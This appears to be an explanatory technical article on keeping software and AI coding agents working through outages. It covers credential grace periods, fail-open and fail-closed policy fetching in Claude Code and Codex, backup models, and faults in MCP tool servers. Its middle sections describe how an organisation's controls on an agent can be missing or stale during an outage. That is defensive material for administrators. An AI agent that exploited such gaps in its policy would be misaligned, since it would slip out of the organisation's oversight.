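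During Apple's outage of 17 November 2026, the company's status page listed a problem for "all users" of iCloud's account and sign-in service, according to Technopolis News' *iCloud, App Store and Apple Music go down* (2026), which adds that such a fault can make an iPhone ask for the password again. Some people reported that they could not activate a new iPhone. Others were unexpectedly signed out, Sykes wrote in *Apple services hit by widespread outage affecting iCloud, App Store and more* (2026). Apple blamed an "internal update" and ruled out a cyberattack. It had restored most services by that evening, though some developer services took about five hours longer, according to Tsai's *Apple and Other Outages* (2026).

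Apple has reason to block activation when its servers do not answer, since the same check can stop a thief from setting up a stolen phone. Blocking it also affects only people with a new or newly erased phone. Signing users out is more damaging because it extends the outage to people who were already signed in. The disruption can also outlast the outage, since each of them has to enter a password again after the servers recover.

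Apple has not explained why it happened. One common cause is a program that treats every failed check as a rejection. If the server replies that a credential is invalid, the program should delete it. If the server returns an error or doesn't reply, the credential is still unchecked, so the program should keep it and try again later.

### When a slow answer is worse than none

On 12 November 2020, the day Apple released macOS Big Sur, applications on Macs around the world took minutes to open or seemed to freeze. When a user opens an application, the Mac may check with an Apple server whether Apple has revoked the developer's certificate, for instance because the developer distributed malware. The check fails open, meaning that the application still opens if the Mac cannot reach the server. That day the Macs could reach the server, but it replied extremely slowly, so they waited for the reply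 instead of opening the applications. Owners who disconnected from the internet could open their applications normally.

The designers had planned for an unreachable server, and the fallback worked once Macs could not connect at all. The check needed a short time limit, after which the Mac would treat the lack of a response as a failure. Apple later said it would add stronger protection against server failures.

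The time limit on each check matters more when a program makes several checks in a row. Suppose a program makes four checks when it opens, and each waits up to 30 seconds for a reply. If the server never replies, the user waits two minutes. A two-second limit reduces this to eight seconds. If the program also remembers the first failure and skips the other three checks, the wait is two seconds. It can then test the server again in the background every few minutes. If the limit is too short, though, the program will mistake a slow home connection for an outage and skip checks it could have completed.

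Home devices can also carry out commands late. *Google Home devices not listening to you today?* (Schenck, 2026) reports that on 30 June 2026 some Google Home devices took up to a minute to respond or timed out. In the August outage, an Android Central editor asked Google's assistant to turn off a television and got an error message. A second request, about a minute later, worked after roughly 30 seconds. That delay is harmless for a television, but a lock that opens half a minute late, after its owner has walked away, is dangerous. Commands to locks and heaters should carry an expiry time of a few seconds, so that the device discards any that arrive late.

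### Grace periods

A grace period is a compromise between the two ways of handling a failed check. The software fails open until the period ends and then fails closed. Paid software often has a long grace period. As of 2025, Microsoft 365's desktop programs had to go online at least once every 31 days. Otherwise, users could open and print documents but not edit them. Adobe let people on annual Creative Cloud plans work offline for up to 99 days, and people on monthly plans for up to 30.

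These periods run from the last successful check, so software may have fewer than 31 or 99 days left when an outage begins. A copy of Microsoft 365 that last went online 30 days before Microsoft's licensing servers fail has one day left.

Sign-in credentials usually expire much sooner. Suppose a credential lasts 24 hours and each copy renews its credential after 12. If the copies are always on and renew at different times, the credentials' ages at any moment are spread evenly between 0 and 12 hours. When the sign-in service fails, every copy therefore has between 12 and 24 hours left. An outage of *D* hours, where *D* is between 12 and 24, locks out a share of copies equal to (*D* − 12)/12.

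| Length of outage | Copies locked out by the end | Average time lost per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | None | None |
| 15 hours | 25% | 23 minutes |
| 18 hours | 50% | 1.5 hours |
| 24 hours | 100% | 6 hours |

The last column is the average over all copies, including those that lose nothing, and equals (*D* − 12)²/24 hours. Without a grace period, every copy would stop working for the whole outage.

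This arrangement would have kept every copy working through Google's 47-minute outage in 2020 if sign-in had been the only thing that failed. In a 17-hour outage, as long as the Nest cameras', it would have locked out about 42% of copies. But a grace period covers only functions that run on the device. It cannot help anyone read email on Google's servers, because Google has to check the user's identity there.

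A vendor can protect against longer outages by renewing credentials more often, without making them last longer. If copies renew their 24-hour credentials every hour, each has at least 23 hours left when an outage begins, so a 17-hour outage locks nobody out. More frequent renewal increases traffic, from about 23 requests a second for a million copies renewing every 12 hours to about 278 if they renew every hour.

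The calculation is too optimistic for computers that people switch off at night. If office laptops shut down at 6 p.m. with credentials aged between 0 and 12 hours, those credentials are between 15 and 27 hours old when the laptops start again at 9 a.m., and a quarter have already expired. If the sign-in service is down at 9 a.m., even for ten minutes, a quarter of the staff cannot start work. Many credentials can also expire at about the same time. If an update restarts every copy at 2 a.m. and they all renew at once, an outage that begins soon afterwards has no effect on users for almost 24 hours, then locks them all out within minutes.

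### How long a grace period should be

A long grace period mainly benefits honest users, who are usually the great majority. They have paid or signed in, and nothing about them has changed since the last check, so refusing them protects nobody. The grace period also gives the vendor time to repair its servers before customers notice, and lets people work on planes and in places with poor connections.

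The argument against is that when an employer dismisses someone or an owner reports a laptop stolen, the vendor can withdraw access at once, but the copy keeps working until it next contacts the vendor or its grace period ends. With the 24-hour credential, a laptop that stays online loses access at its next renewal, within 12 hours and after 6 on average. A thief who keeps it offline has between 12 and 24 hours of access, or 18 on average. With a 99-day grace period, the thief could have more than three months.

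A thief also has to get past the laptop's screen lock, which a grace period does not weaken. The harm a thief or former employee could do with the access matters more. A photo editor's vendor loses at most one month's fee if someone keeps access for an extra month, but one more day with a hospital's patient records, or with a working code for someone's front door, could cause irreversible harm.

It makes sense, then, to set the period separately for each function, even within one product. After its last contact with the vendor, a lock could accept a resident's stored code for months but a cleaner's for only a day, and it could refuse to add new codes while offline. An office program could let users edit local files for a month but require a new check before opening confidential ones. An AI agent's managed policy raises a similar question, but the outdated item may be a rule that restrains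 the agent.

Grace periods also rely on the device's clock. A user might set the clock back to gain time, so the program should store the latest time it has recorded and not rely on any earlier one. A power cut can also erase the time from a small device, which then can't tell whether a credential has expired until the connection returns. The maker has to decide in advance what the device will assume in that case. A front-door lock should assume that the resident's code is still valid but that the cleaner's code has expired.

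## Deciding whether an agent may start without its current policy

A local agent can't work without its hosted model. If the policy service fails but the model is still available, the agent can still edit files and run commands, but it may do so under old rules or none.

A machine's policy is current if it matches the organisation's latest version, stale if the organisation has changed the rules since the machine last fetched them, and absent if the machine has no copy. Suppose an employer bans a tool server on Tuesday evening, and the policy service fails overnight. A laptop that last fetched the rules on Tuesday afternoon has a stale policy on Wednesday and still allows the tool server. A new laptop set up on Wednesday has no policy, so only the program's defaults and the user's settings limit the agent.

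Using a saved policy during an outage is like accepting a credential for a grace period after it expires. While the service is down, the program can check the age of its copy but not whether the policy has since changed. If the organisation rarely changes its rules, most saved copies will still be correct. Having no policy is more serious because none of the organisation's rules apply.

### How Claude Code handles a failed fetch

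Organisations on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans can write a policy in a web console. According to Anthropic's documentation as of late November 2026, Claude Code fetches this policy at startup and checks for changes every hour while a session is open.

On a machine with a saved copy of the policy, Claude Code applies the copy immediately and fetches the latest version in the background. If the fetch fails, it keeps using the saved copy and warns the user. Anthropic mentions no age limit on the copy in this case.

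A few saved values don't apply until a fetch succeeds. They include network proxies and credentials, which could otherwise redirect or interfere with the request that checks the policy. Remote tool servers supplied through the policy also have to wait for the fetch. Claude Code waits up to 30 seconds and then starts without them, so a developer with a saved policy can still lose some functions during an outage.

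On a machine without a saved copy of the policy, Claude Code waits up to five seconds for the policy if the developer is signing in. Otherwise it opens the session at once and applies the policy when it arrives, so the agent briefly runs without it even when the service is healthy. If the fetch fails, Claude Code continues without the server's policy and warns the user. Any rules the organisation has placed on the machine itself still apply.

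Some machines that have been in use for months may also lack a saved copy. Certain settings, such as a script that runs after every edit, need the user's approval. Claude Code can't show the approval request in an unattended run, in the VS Code extension's chat panel or in the desktop app's Code tab, so it applies the new policy to that run without saving it. A build server where nobody opens an interactive session could therefore have no policy when the service fails, and so could the machine of a developer who works only in VS Code. An administrator can check a machine with `claude doctor`, which reports whether the fetch succeeded and, if not, whether a saved policy applies.

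Administrators can use the `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` setting to make Claude Code wait at startup for a fresh policy and exit if the fetch fails, even if it has a saved copy. The sign-in commands still work. The setting affects only startup. An open session continues if its hourly policy check fails, so a developer who started work before the fault can carry on.

Claude Code saves this setting with the rest of the policy, so it applies at later starts even before Claude Code reaches the server. A new machine has not received the setting yet, so the administrator also has to put it on each machine to cover first launches.

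Anthropic can also require Claude Code to have an organisation's settings, either freshly fetched or in a recent saved copy, before a session starts, whatever the administrator has chosen. Anthropic does not define "recent". A developer whose sign-in has expired must also sign in again.

Organisations that reach Claude through another cloud provider can run a gateway, a server of their own that supplies the policy. If Claude Code can't reach the gateway at startup, it exits instead of using its saved copy of the policy. The organisation therefore has to keep the gateway running so that its developers can start Claude Code.

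### Which account of Codex is current

Published accounts of Codex conflict, partly because OpenAI changed the program several times in 2026:

- 30 January: Codex began fetching policies for enterprise customers, according to the commit log from OpenAI (2026). If the fetch failed, Codex continued without the policy. The programmer listed a switch to failing closed as work still to do.
- 11 February: Codex began saving a signed copy of the policy, valid for one hour.
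- 27 February: OpenAI cut the copy's life to 30 minutes, made Codex refresh it every five minutes while running, and made the command-line program fail closed.
- 16 March: Comments in OpenAI's source code described the fetch as failing closed for Business and Enterprise accounts, and the code matched them.
- 11 May: Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Enterprise Managed Configuration*, wrote that Codex skips the cloud policy if it has no saved copy and the fetch fails.
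- 6 June: OpenAI's documentation gave the same account, calling the policy "best-effort".
- 12 August: Vaughan (2026), in *Agentic Configuration Management*, wrote that Codex refuses to start in this situation, citing newer OpenAI documentation.

Codex today most likely refuses to start, because the August account is the latest and agrees with the March code. Vaughan relied on OpenAI's documentation both times, so the two articles probably differ because OpenAI corrected outdated documentation. The March code isn't conclusive on its own, because OpenAI was reworking this part of Codex in late May, when it merged joeflorencio-openai's *Add cloud-managed config layer support* (2026). An administrator who depends on the answer should test the current version on a machine with no saved policy.

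In the March code, Codex starts with a valid saved copy without contacting the server. If it has none, it tries to fetch one up to five times within 15 seconds, then reports an error. Because a saved copy is valid for 30 minutes, Codex can start without the service for up to that long, but a new session can also miss a rule change for that long. Lengthening the limit would help during outages but could delay new rules. Claude Code avoids this conflict by applying its saved copy immediately and checking for a newer one at every start.

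### A two-hour fault at a company with 5,000 developers

Suppose a company has 5,000 developers, 2% of them on new machines. Its policy service fails just before 9 a.m. and returns at 11, while the hosted model and sign-in keep working. Developers with older machines all shut them down at 6 p.m. the day before, and everyone starts a session at 9. The 4,900 older machines have a saved policy, but the 100 new ones don't.

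The table assumes that Anthropic would count the saved copies as recent and that Codex still has its 30-minute limit. In the baseline row, the company has already put a strict set of rules on each machine, while the machines in the other rows have no such rules.

| Choice | Work under the saved policy | Work under the baseline | Work without company rules | Cannot start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's default | 4,900 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
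| Claude Code's default, with a baseline | 4,900 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code, where Anthropic requires the settings | 4,900 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Code exits if the fetch fails; setting on the server only | 0 | 0 | 100 | 4,900 |
| Claude Code exits if the fetch fails; setting also on each machine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Codex, as described in August | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Codex, as described in June | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 0 |

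Turning on `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` only on the server stops the 4,900 developers who have a saved policy but lets the other 100 work without one, because those 100 developers' machines have never received the setting.

Under Claude Code's default, those 100 developers each work without the company's rules for two hours, or 200 hours in total. The total could reach 300, because a session that started without the policy may not check again until an hour after the service returns.

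Developers using Codex on new machines are in almost the same position as those on older ones, because every saved copy of the policy expired overnight. If the fault had begun at noon, developers with Codex open would have had copies that were valid for about another 25 to 30 minutes. They could have started new sessions during that time, and their open sessions would have continued.

Whether an agent may start without its current policy matters much less when the vendor's whole service fails. Claude Code normally fetches its policy from the same address it uses to reach the model, so a developer who can't reach that address can't use the agent anyway.

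### When to fail closed

Whether to stop an agent depends on what the missing rules would have prevented. Suppose an hour without the agent costs $50 in lost work, and the worst action the policy blocks would cost the company $500,000. Without the policy, stopping the agent is worthwhile when the chance of that action exceeds 50/500,000, or 1 in 10,000, per hour of use.

Using a saved policy can do harm only if the policy has changed since the last fetch. In the example, the machines last checked between 5 and 6 p.m., so their copies are up to 18 hours old by 11 a.m. If the company changes its policy 24 times a year, at random times, the chance that an 18-hour-old copy is out of date is about 24 × 18/8,760, or 5%. Even if every change added a vital rule, stopping the agent would be worthwhile only if, without that rule, it had more than about a 1 in 500 chance per hour of taking the damaging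 action.

Stopping all 5,000 developers for two hours, at $50 an hour each, would cost $500,000, as much as the accident the stoppage was meant to prevent. Stopping only the 100 without a policy would cost $10,000.

Older copies are riskier. With the same rate of changes, a laptop unused for two weeks has about a 60% chance of holding a stale policy. A saved policy should therefore have an age limit, but for most office work a few days is more sensible than 30 minutes. A 24-hour limit would have kept the 4,900 developers in the example working, and a three-day limit would also cover a fault on a Monday morning.

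This calculation assumes that changes come at random, which is its weak point. Companies often tighten their rules because they have just learned of a danger, and a stale copy then lacks the rule that matters most. An administrator who urgently needs to ban a tool server can send the ban through device-management software. Claude Code normally ignores most rules on the machine if it has a policy from the server, but Anthropic's documentation lists banned tool servers as an exception from version 2.1.273 onward. The ban therefore applies even when Claude Code is using an old saved policy.

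Failing closed is also sensible for unattended agents with access to anything valuable, because nobody is there to read a warning that the policy is missing, and these agents are more likely to lack a saved copy of it.

### When to keep a strict local baseline

If a company can put rules on its machines before developers receive them, starting the agent under those baseline rules is usually better than refusing to start it. The rules might let the agent read a project but not change it, and keep it away from password files. A new employee could still ask the agent questions about the code during the fault. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes combining cloud policies with rules on employees' machines to keep a "consistent baseline" while testing different configurations by team.

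By default, Claude Code takes most rules from the highest-ranked source that has any, and the server ranks above the machine. Most of the machine's baseline therefore takes effect only when the server's policy is absent, so it can be much stricter than the everyday rules. Some restrictions, including certain limits on network access, apply from every source, so the administrator should leave them out of the baseline unless developers can work with them every day. Since version 2.1.242, administrators can merge all the sources instead, which makes the baseline a permanent part of the policy.

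Where Anthropic requires the server's settings, the 100 developers in the example would be locked out even with a baseline on their machines, because the program would not start.

Codex has the same problem if it still works as it did in March, when it fetched a policy for every Business and Enterprise account. A fault could then have stopped Codex even at a company that kept all its rules on its own machines. A Codex baseline can still restrict the agent in normal use because, according to OpenAI's June documentation, the cloud policy overrides the rules on the machine only for the settings it contains. A company that wants a strict baseline but looser everyday rules therefore has to set each looser rule in the cloud policy.

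Vendors could build a baseline policy into the program, which would also protect machines that the company doesn't manage, such as contractors' own laptops. According to documentation from the data company Snowflake, its CoCo Desktop app opens in a restricted mode when its policy file is malformed or unreadable. This mode denies actions by default and shows a banner. An agent could treat a failed policy fetch the same way if it had no saved copy. Until vendors offer this, refusing to start is the safer choice on an unmanaged machine that holds sensitive data.

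Anthropic describes server-managed settings as a control on the user's machine and "not a security boundary". Even a current policy should not be the only protection against a disastrous action. If an agent must never delete a company's production database, the company should give it an account that lacks permission to delete it. The database will then reject the deletion whether the agent's policy is current, stale or absent.

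## Keeping a local agent working when its hosted model fails

A local agent can keep working with an outdated policy, but it needs its hosted model to choose each step. If it can't reach the model, its task stops, although anything it has already started on the user's machine may continue.

### What stops and what carries on

Suppose a developer asks an agent to rename a function that appears in 12 files, and the model becomes unreachable after the seventh. Seven files now use the new name and five still use the old one, so the program will not run. The damage is easy to repair, but a colleague who receives these files could spend an hour looking for a bug. The agent can avoid the problem by working in a separate copy of the project, such as a branch in the version-control system Git, and merging its changes only after the tests pass.

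A command that the agent has already started runs as an ordinary process on the machine and does not need the model. A test run will finish, and the program can keep the output until the model returns. The danger is in commands that the agent was going to stop. If it rented a cloud server for a ten-minute test, the server keeps running during the outage and the company keeps paying for it. To prevent this, the server needs a time limit set when it starts.

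When the hosted model fails, scheduled jobs fail only if they use it. A backup script that an agent wrote last month still runs every night, but a nightly job that starts an agent to review the day's code fails at its first request. During the outages of 3 September 2026, the coding tool Cursor reported degraded service for its automations, cloud agents, review agents and all its Grok models (Lyon, 2026, *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage*). Whoever schedules such a job should decide in advance whether to run it late if an outage stops it, because a late code review is still useful but a late reminder to customers may not be.

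The connection can also break in the middle of a step. If the model's reply is incomplete, the program should discard it and ask again, because half an instruction to edit a file could ruin the file. Asking again costs a little money but changes nothing on the machine. If the command has already run and only the report back to the model failed, the program should resend the saved output instead of running the command again. Repeating a test is harmless, but repeating a command that adds a $100 credit to a customer's account would credit the customer twice. The program therefore has to record each command before running it and each result as soon as it arrives. If, after a crash, it finds a command with no recorded result, it should check what happened or ask the user.

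Error codes can be misleading. On the night of 2 June 2026, OpenAI's servers wrongly rejected Codex requests with code 429, according to OpenAI (2026). That code normally means a customer has sent too many requests, so a user who trusted the code might have bought a larger allowance unnecessarily. In an outage on 25 July, OpenAI's fourth incident in four days, users received code 503, which means the service is unavailable, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026).

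A program can treat both codes as temporary and retry after increasingly long waits. If the first wait is one second and each wait is double the last, up to 60 seconds, ten retries take about five minutes. That is enough for a brief fault, but many outages last half an hour or more, and the program then needs a backup model or a way to pause.

### Three outages on one morning

On Thursday, 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages within a few hours of each other. The table gives the times in UTC, seven hours ahead of San Francisco. The times come from the companies' status pages and statements, as recorded by Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and WIRED.

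| Company | Products | Start | End | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude's website and API (the interface for other programs), Claude Code, Claude Cowork | 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| SpaceXAI | Grok's website, API and phone apps, and Grok on X | 13:30 | 17:05 | An outage at its Memphis computing center |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, Codex | 14:43 | 15:17 or 16:55 | A routing error |

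Anthropic first named three affected models and then, at 13:50, posted what it called an exhaustive list of seven: Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1, Mythos 5, Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6. By 15:25 only Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 still had more errors than usual, so using Opus 4.8 as the backup for Opus 5 would not have helped.

Sonnet 5 was not on the list, but it had a separate fault that day that lasted 22 minutes, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors for Claude Sonnet 5* (2026). IsDown logged the fault from 12:37 to 12:56 p.m. without giving a time zone. The fault ended before the main outage began if those times are UTC, or started after the main outage ended if they are US Eastern. US Eastern fits better with WIRED's account of brief trouble with Sonnet 5 shortly after 9 a.m. in San Francisco. Either way, Sonnet 5 was probably usable for most of the three hours.

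OpenAI's statements give different end times for its outage. A spokesperson told WIRED that the company had fixed the routing error by about 15:17. But OpenAI's status log, copied in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), shows a mitigation at 15:50 and the incident closed at 16:55. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) describes two separate periods of errors. If that is right, someone who went back to Codex at 15:20 may have lost access again.

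The day after the outages, Cornelißen (2026) wrote in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* that some Codex users had to pair their mobile devices again. In its notice, OpenAI warned only that some users of Codex's remote control "may need to pair their mobile device again", and gave no number. Any re-pairing would make this a mixed failure, because users would have to do it on their own devices after the servers had recovered. Needing to re-pair would not have stopped anyone from using Codex directly on their computer.

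Some users also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google's status page showed no incident, and Lyon quotes someone who found Gemini 3.8 Flash still working. Gemini was therefore probably available as a backup for most people.

Cornelißen also wrote, wrongly, that none of the three providers had named a cause. SpaceXAI had blamed its Memphis center and apologized to its "impacted compute partners", as Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports, and OpenAI had blamed a routing error. OpenAI has since published a write-up with further detail on its status page.

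A link between the Claude and Grok outages is plausible. Anthropic rents all the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. But SpaceXAI did not name the partners it meant, and Anthropic declined to comment to WIRED. Anthropic also uses computers from other suppliers, including Amazon and Google, so it could have had a fault of its own that morning.

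There is less reason to connect OpenAI's outage with the other two, since it began 80 minutes after Claude's. ITPro mentions a theory from X users that people who had lost Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI's statement to WIRED does not mention extra traffic. Others blamed Cloudflare or Microsoft Azure, two companies that many websites rely on, but WIRED found that neither had reported an outage that day. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* notes that no vendor had linked the incidents.

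### Choosing a backup

IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) describes four levels at which an AI service can fail: the product people see; the provider's own systems for sign-in, routing and allocating capacity; the cloud underneath; and the network connection to the user. A backup helps only if it doesn't depend on the level that failed. Even then, it may be less capable than the usual model, behave in untested ways, or need different permissions.

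| Backup | Ability | Tested behaviour | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model from the same provider | Often somewhat weaker | Needs its own tests | Same account and rules |
| The same model through another company's cloud | Same model, though some features may be missing | Mostly carries over | Another account, and perhaps another source of policy |
| Another provider's model | Better at some tasks, worse at others | Needs its own tests, including of how it uses tools | A second company receives the code, and the rules may need rewriting |
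| A smaller model on the machine | Usually much weaker on long tasks | Needs the most testing | The code stays on the machine, but the agent should be allowed to do less |
| A saved pause | No loss, but the work waits | Unchanged | Unchanged, though old approvals may need renewing |

**Another model from the same provider** is the easiest backup to set up, but it can fail in the same outage. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) listed a 31-minute fault on 18 May 2026 in that model alone, so switching to almost any other Claude model should have helped. But Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) recorded an outage of about an hour in September 2025 that affected every model except Sonnet 4.0.

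OpenAI has also had both kinds of fault. On 4 March 2026, an internal scheduling system carried out a large batch of queued actions at once, which for about 30 minutes reduced the capacity for running models. Some models had more errors than others, according to OpenAI (2026), so switching models might have helped. In July, a faulty configuration update prevented an internal service from retrieving user data, which disrupted sign-in across ChatGPT, the API and Codex, OpenAI reported. Switching to another OpenAI model would not have avoided this fault, because it would have needed the same sign-in.

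**The same model through another company's cloud**, such as Claude through Amazon's, avoids faults in the provider's own servers and keeps most of the tested behaviour. It doesn't help if the provider withdraws the model. On 12 June 2026, Amazon revoked all users' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in all regions at Anthropic's request, to comply with a US export control directive. Amazon told customers in a notice, copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), that they could still use its other models, including Opus 4.8. The withdrawal was not permanent, since both models were on Anthropic's list of affected models in September.

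**Using another provider's model** avoids most faults in the first provider's systems, but requires more work on behaviour and permissions. Suppose a company lets Claude Code run tests without approval but forbids it to upload code. If its developers switch to Codex during an outage, those rules will not apply, because Codex has its own policy files. The company has to write equivalent rules for Codex and install them before an outage.

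Some agent programs can keep running by calling a different model. The program still enforces the same rules, but the company may have chosen them after months of experience with the first model. If the company stopped requiring approval for shell commands because Claude rarely made a dangerous mistake, that record doesn't show whether the backup model is as reliable. It is safer to require approval again until the company has tested the backup model.

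Cornelißen gives three conditions for a backup: it runs on different infrastructure, someone has tried it beforehand, and switching to it requires no change to the code. To meet the third condition, the model's address should be in the program's configuration. A team can then switch within minutes, whereas rebuilding and reinstalling its software could take half a day.

A trial can be as simple as giving the backup 20 tasks that the usual model has already completed. This will expose a missing permission or an incompatible tool, but it is too small to reveal much about rare mistakes. If the backup makes no serious mistake in 20 tasks, its true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 tasks without a serious mistake. Few teams will run that many for a backup they may use for ten hours a year, so it makes more sense to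 restrict what the backup can do. For example, it could edit a separate copy of the project but not touch the live database.

**A smaller model on the machine** is the most independent backup, since it keeps running even if the user's internet connection fails. The team has to download the model and buy suitable hardware before the outage, and it needs an agent program that can start without the vendor's sign-in. Cornelißen argues that completing code, summarizing, drafting tests and most everyday work require a much weaker model than the benchmark tables suggest. The article gives no test results for those tasks, but the claim is believable for short ones that a developer checks immediately. The choice of models is also growing. Cornelißen reports that K2 Horizon, a set of six models for hardware ranging from watches to servers, came out on the day of the outages under a licence that lets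 anyone run them.

Long tasks are harder for a small model because its mistakes accumulate. If a hosted model gets 99% of steps right, a local one gets 95% right, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the task, then over 30 steps the hosted model succeeds 74% of the time (0.99^30) and the local one only 21% (0.95^30). Real agents notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the gap may be smaller. Still, a local model that is good at completing lines of code may be a poor replacement for an agent. During an outage, a developer could use it to explain a file or draft one function, and leave a 12-file rename until the hosted model returns.

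**A saved pause** is the only option that keeps the same model and all its tested behaviour. The agent saves the conversation, the list of completed steps, and any commands still running, then waits. Before continuing, it should reread the files, because the developer may have finished some of the edits by hand. It should also ask for approval again before any action whose timing matters. If someone approved a database change for 3 a.m., when few customers are online, and the model comes back at 10 a.m., the agent should not make the change without asking.

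For most interactive work, a sensible default is to pause and let the developer choose whether to use the backup model. Switching automatically is more useful for unattended jobs with a deadline, if the team has tested the backup and limited its permissions. Neither a pause nor a backup model will help if the model is working but a remote tool server has failed. A model that responds but makes bad edits needs a different remedy, because retrying or resuming could add to the damage.

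### What a second provider is worth

Suppose two providers are each down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their faults are independent, both are down at once for 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.0025% of the time, or about 13 minutes a year.

The result changes greatly if some faults affect both providers. Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model for this. It assumes that a share *β* of each provider's downtime comes from causes that stop both at once, and that the rest is independent. If each is down for a fraction *U* of the time, both are down for about

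*βU* + [(1 − *β*)*U*]²

If a tenth of the downtime has a common cause, the common-cause part is 0.1 × 0.005 × 8,760, or about 4.4 hours a year. The independent part adds about 11 minutes, for a total of about 4.6 hours.

| Share of downtime with a common cause | Both providers down, per year |
|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes |
| 0.5% | 26 minutes |
| 5% | 2.4 hours |
| 10% | 4.6 hours |
| 50% | 22 hours |
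| 100% | 44 hours |

If a common cause accounts for only 0.5% of each provider's downtime, the time that both are down doubles. The assumption that each provider is down 0.5% of the time may also be optimistic. Wu found an average close to 1% for 17 AI vendors. If each provider were down 1% of the time, and a tenth of that downtime came from common causes, both would be down for about 9.5 hours a year.

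A common cause matters less to the average developer than these figures suggest. If outages come at random times, a developer who works 2,000 hours a year with a single provider would lose about ten of them, or $500 at $50 an hour. A second provider would save about $498 of this if all faults were independent and about $448 if a tenth of the downtime had a common cause, because most outages would affect only one provider in either case. The common cause matters much more to a team that has to keep an agent available at all hours, since the team would have no model for 20 times as long as it would if all faults were independent.

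These savings assume that switching is instant and that the backup is just as good. If outages last 30 minutes and switching takes 15, the $448 saving falls to $224. A second subscription at $20 a month costs $240 a year, which is more than it would save. A pay-per-use account could still be worthwhile, as could switching only during longer outages.

The outages of 3 September do not provide a good estimate of *β*, because their overlap could easily be a coincidence. Claude and OpenAI's products were both failing for at least 34 minutes that morning, more than twice the 13 minutes expected in a year if faults are independent. But the 13 minutes is an average over many years. If each provider is down 0.5% of the time in outages of an hour and a half, independent faults will overlap about once every three or four years, for 45 minutes on average. CircleID points out that separate faults at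 the same time can cause much the same trouble as a shared one for a company whose only fallback is another hosted provider.

A company choosing a second provider can check for shared points of failure by asking both providers where their models run and which networks they depend on. Because Anthropic rents computers from SpaceX, Claude and Grok could share a fault even if they did not in September. On 23 July 2026, failed network maintenance at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers disrupted traffic in one region. OpenAI's services first recovered after about three and a half hours, but the infrastructure provider's automatic defenses against malicious traffic then caused a second disruption, and the last services recovered almost seven hours after the start, according to OpenAI (2026). A backup that depended on the same network in that region could have failed too.

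A customer's own setup can also cut off both the main and backup model providers at once. This happens if the company sends every model request through one proxy server and that server crashes, or if the office's only internet connection fails. To find such shared points of failure, the company can block its main provider's address, switch to the backup, and check that a complete task still works.

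## Handling a tool server that fails during a task

When a tool server fails, the hosted model still works, so the agent can repeat the call, choose another tool, answer from memory, or stop and ask. Some of these choices do more harm than the outage. An agent that can't reach a price list might quote a customer an old price from memory, and one that loses contact with a payment service and repeats the call might charge the customer twice.

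### How an agent calls a tool

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the agent program runs a separate client for each tool server, as *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) explains. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out how a call works:

1. The client asks the server for its list of tools. Each entry gives the tool's name, what it does and what inputs it accepts.
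2. The program shows the list to the model.
3. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, such as a customer number and an amount.
4. The client sends the call, and the server carries it out.
5. The program passes the result to the model, which chooses the next step.

A server can report failure in two ways. A tool error is an ordinary reply marked as failed, with an explanation such as "the departure date must be in the future". The program should pass it to the model, which can often correct the call. A protocol error means that the server broke down or that the request was faulty, for example because it named an unknown tool. The specification lets the program decide whether to show protocol errors to the model, but Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, part of the guide to its TypeScript software, says the model never sees them. A program that hides a protocol error should still tell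 the model that the call failed.

If the server crashes or the connection breaks, no error message arrives, so the program has to stop waiting after a set time and write its own message to the model.

### Four faults

| Fault | Example | What the agent receives | Safe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | A search server crashes | A timeout or connection error | Repeat the search a few times, then report the gap |
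| Late answer | A stock price arrives after the program has stopped waiting | A timeout, then an unexpected reply | Discard the reply and ask again if the price still matters |
| Wrong or partial answer | A server returns 40 of 60 unpaid invoices | An apparent success | Compare the result with a total or a second source |
| Action done but never confirmed | A service charges a card, but its reply is lost | A timeout | Repeat the call only if the service can recognize the repeat; otherwise check, or ask a person |

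The first and last faults look the same to the agent when the call times out. If the call only reads information, the difference hardly matters, because repeating it does no harm. If the call changes something, the agent has to consider that the change may already have happened.

Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) tells programs to cancel a call that times out and to ignore any later reply. But the server may finish the work before the cancellation arrives, so a cancelled payment may still have gone through.

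Wrong answers are the hardest to detect because nothing signals a fault. A server can publish the format its results should have, and the program can reject any result that doesn't match. This check catches a temperature sent as a word, but not one sent as 27 when the true value is 72.

### A payment that goes through without a confirmation

Suppose an agent has to charge a customer $80 for invoice 4417:

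1. The agent calls the payment tool, and the program waits up to 30 seconds.
2. The service charges the card, but the connection breaks before its reply arrives.
3. The model receives a timeout message and calls the tool again.
4. The service treats this as a new request and charges another $80.

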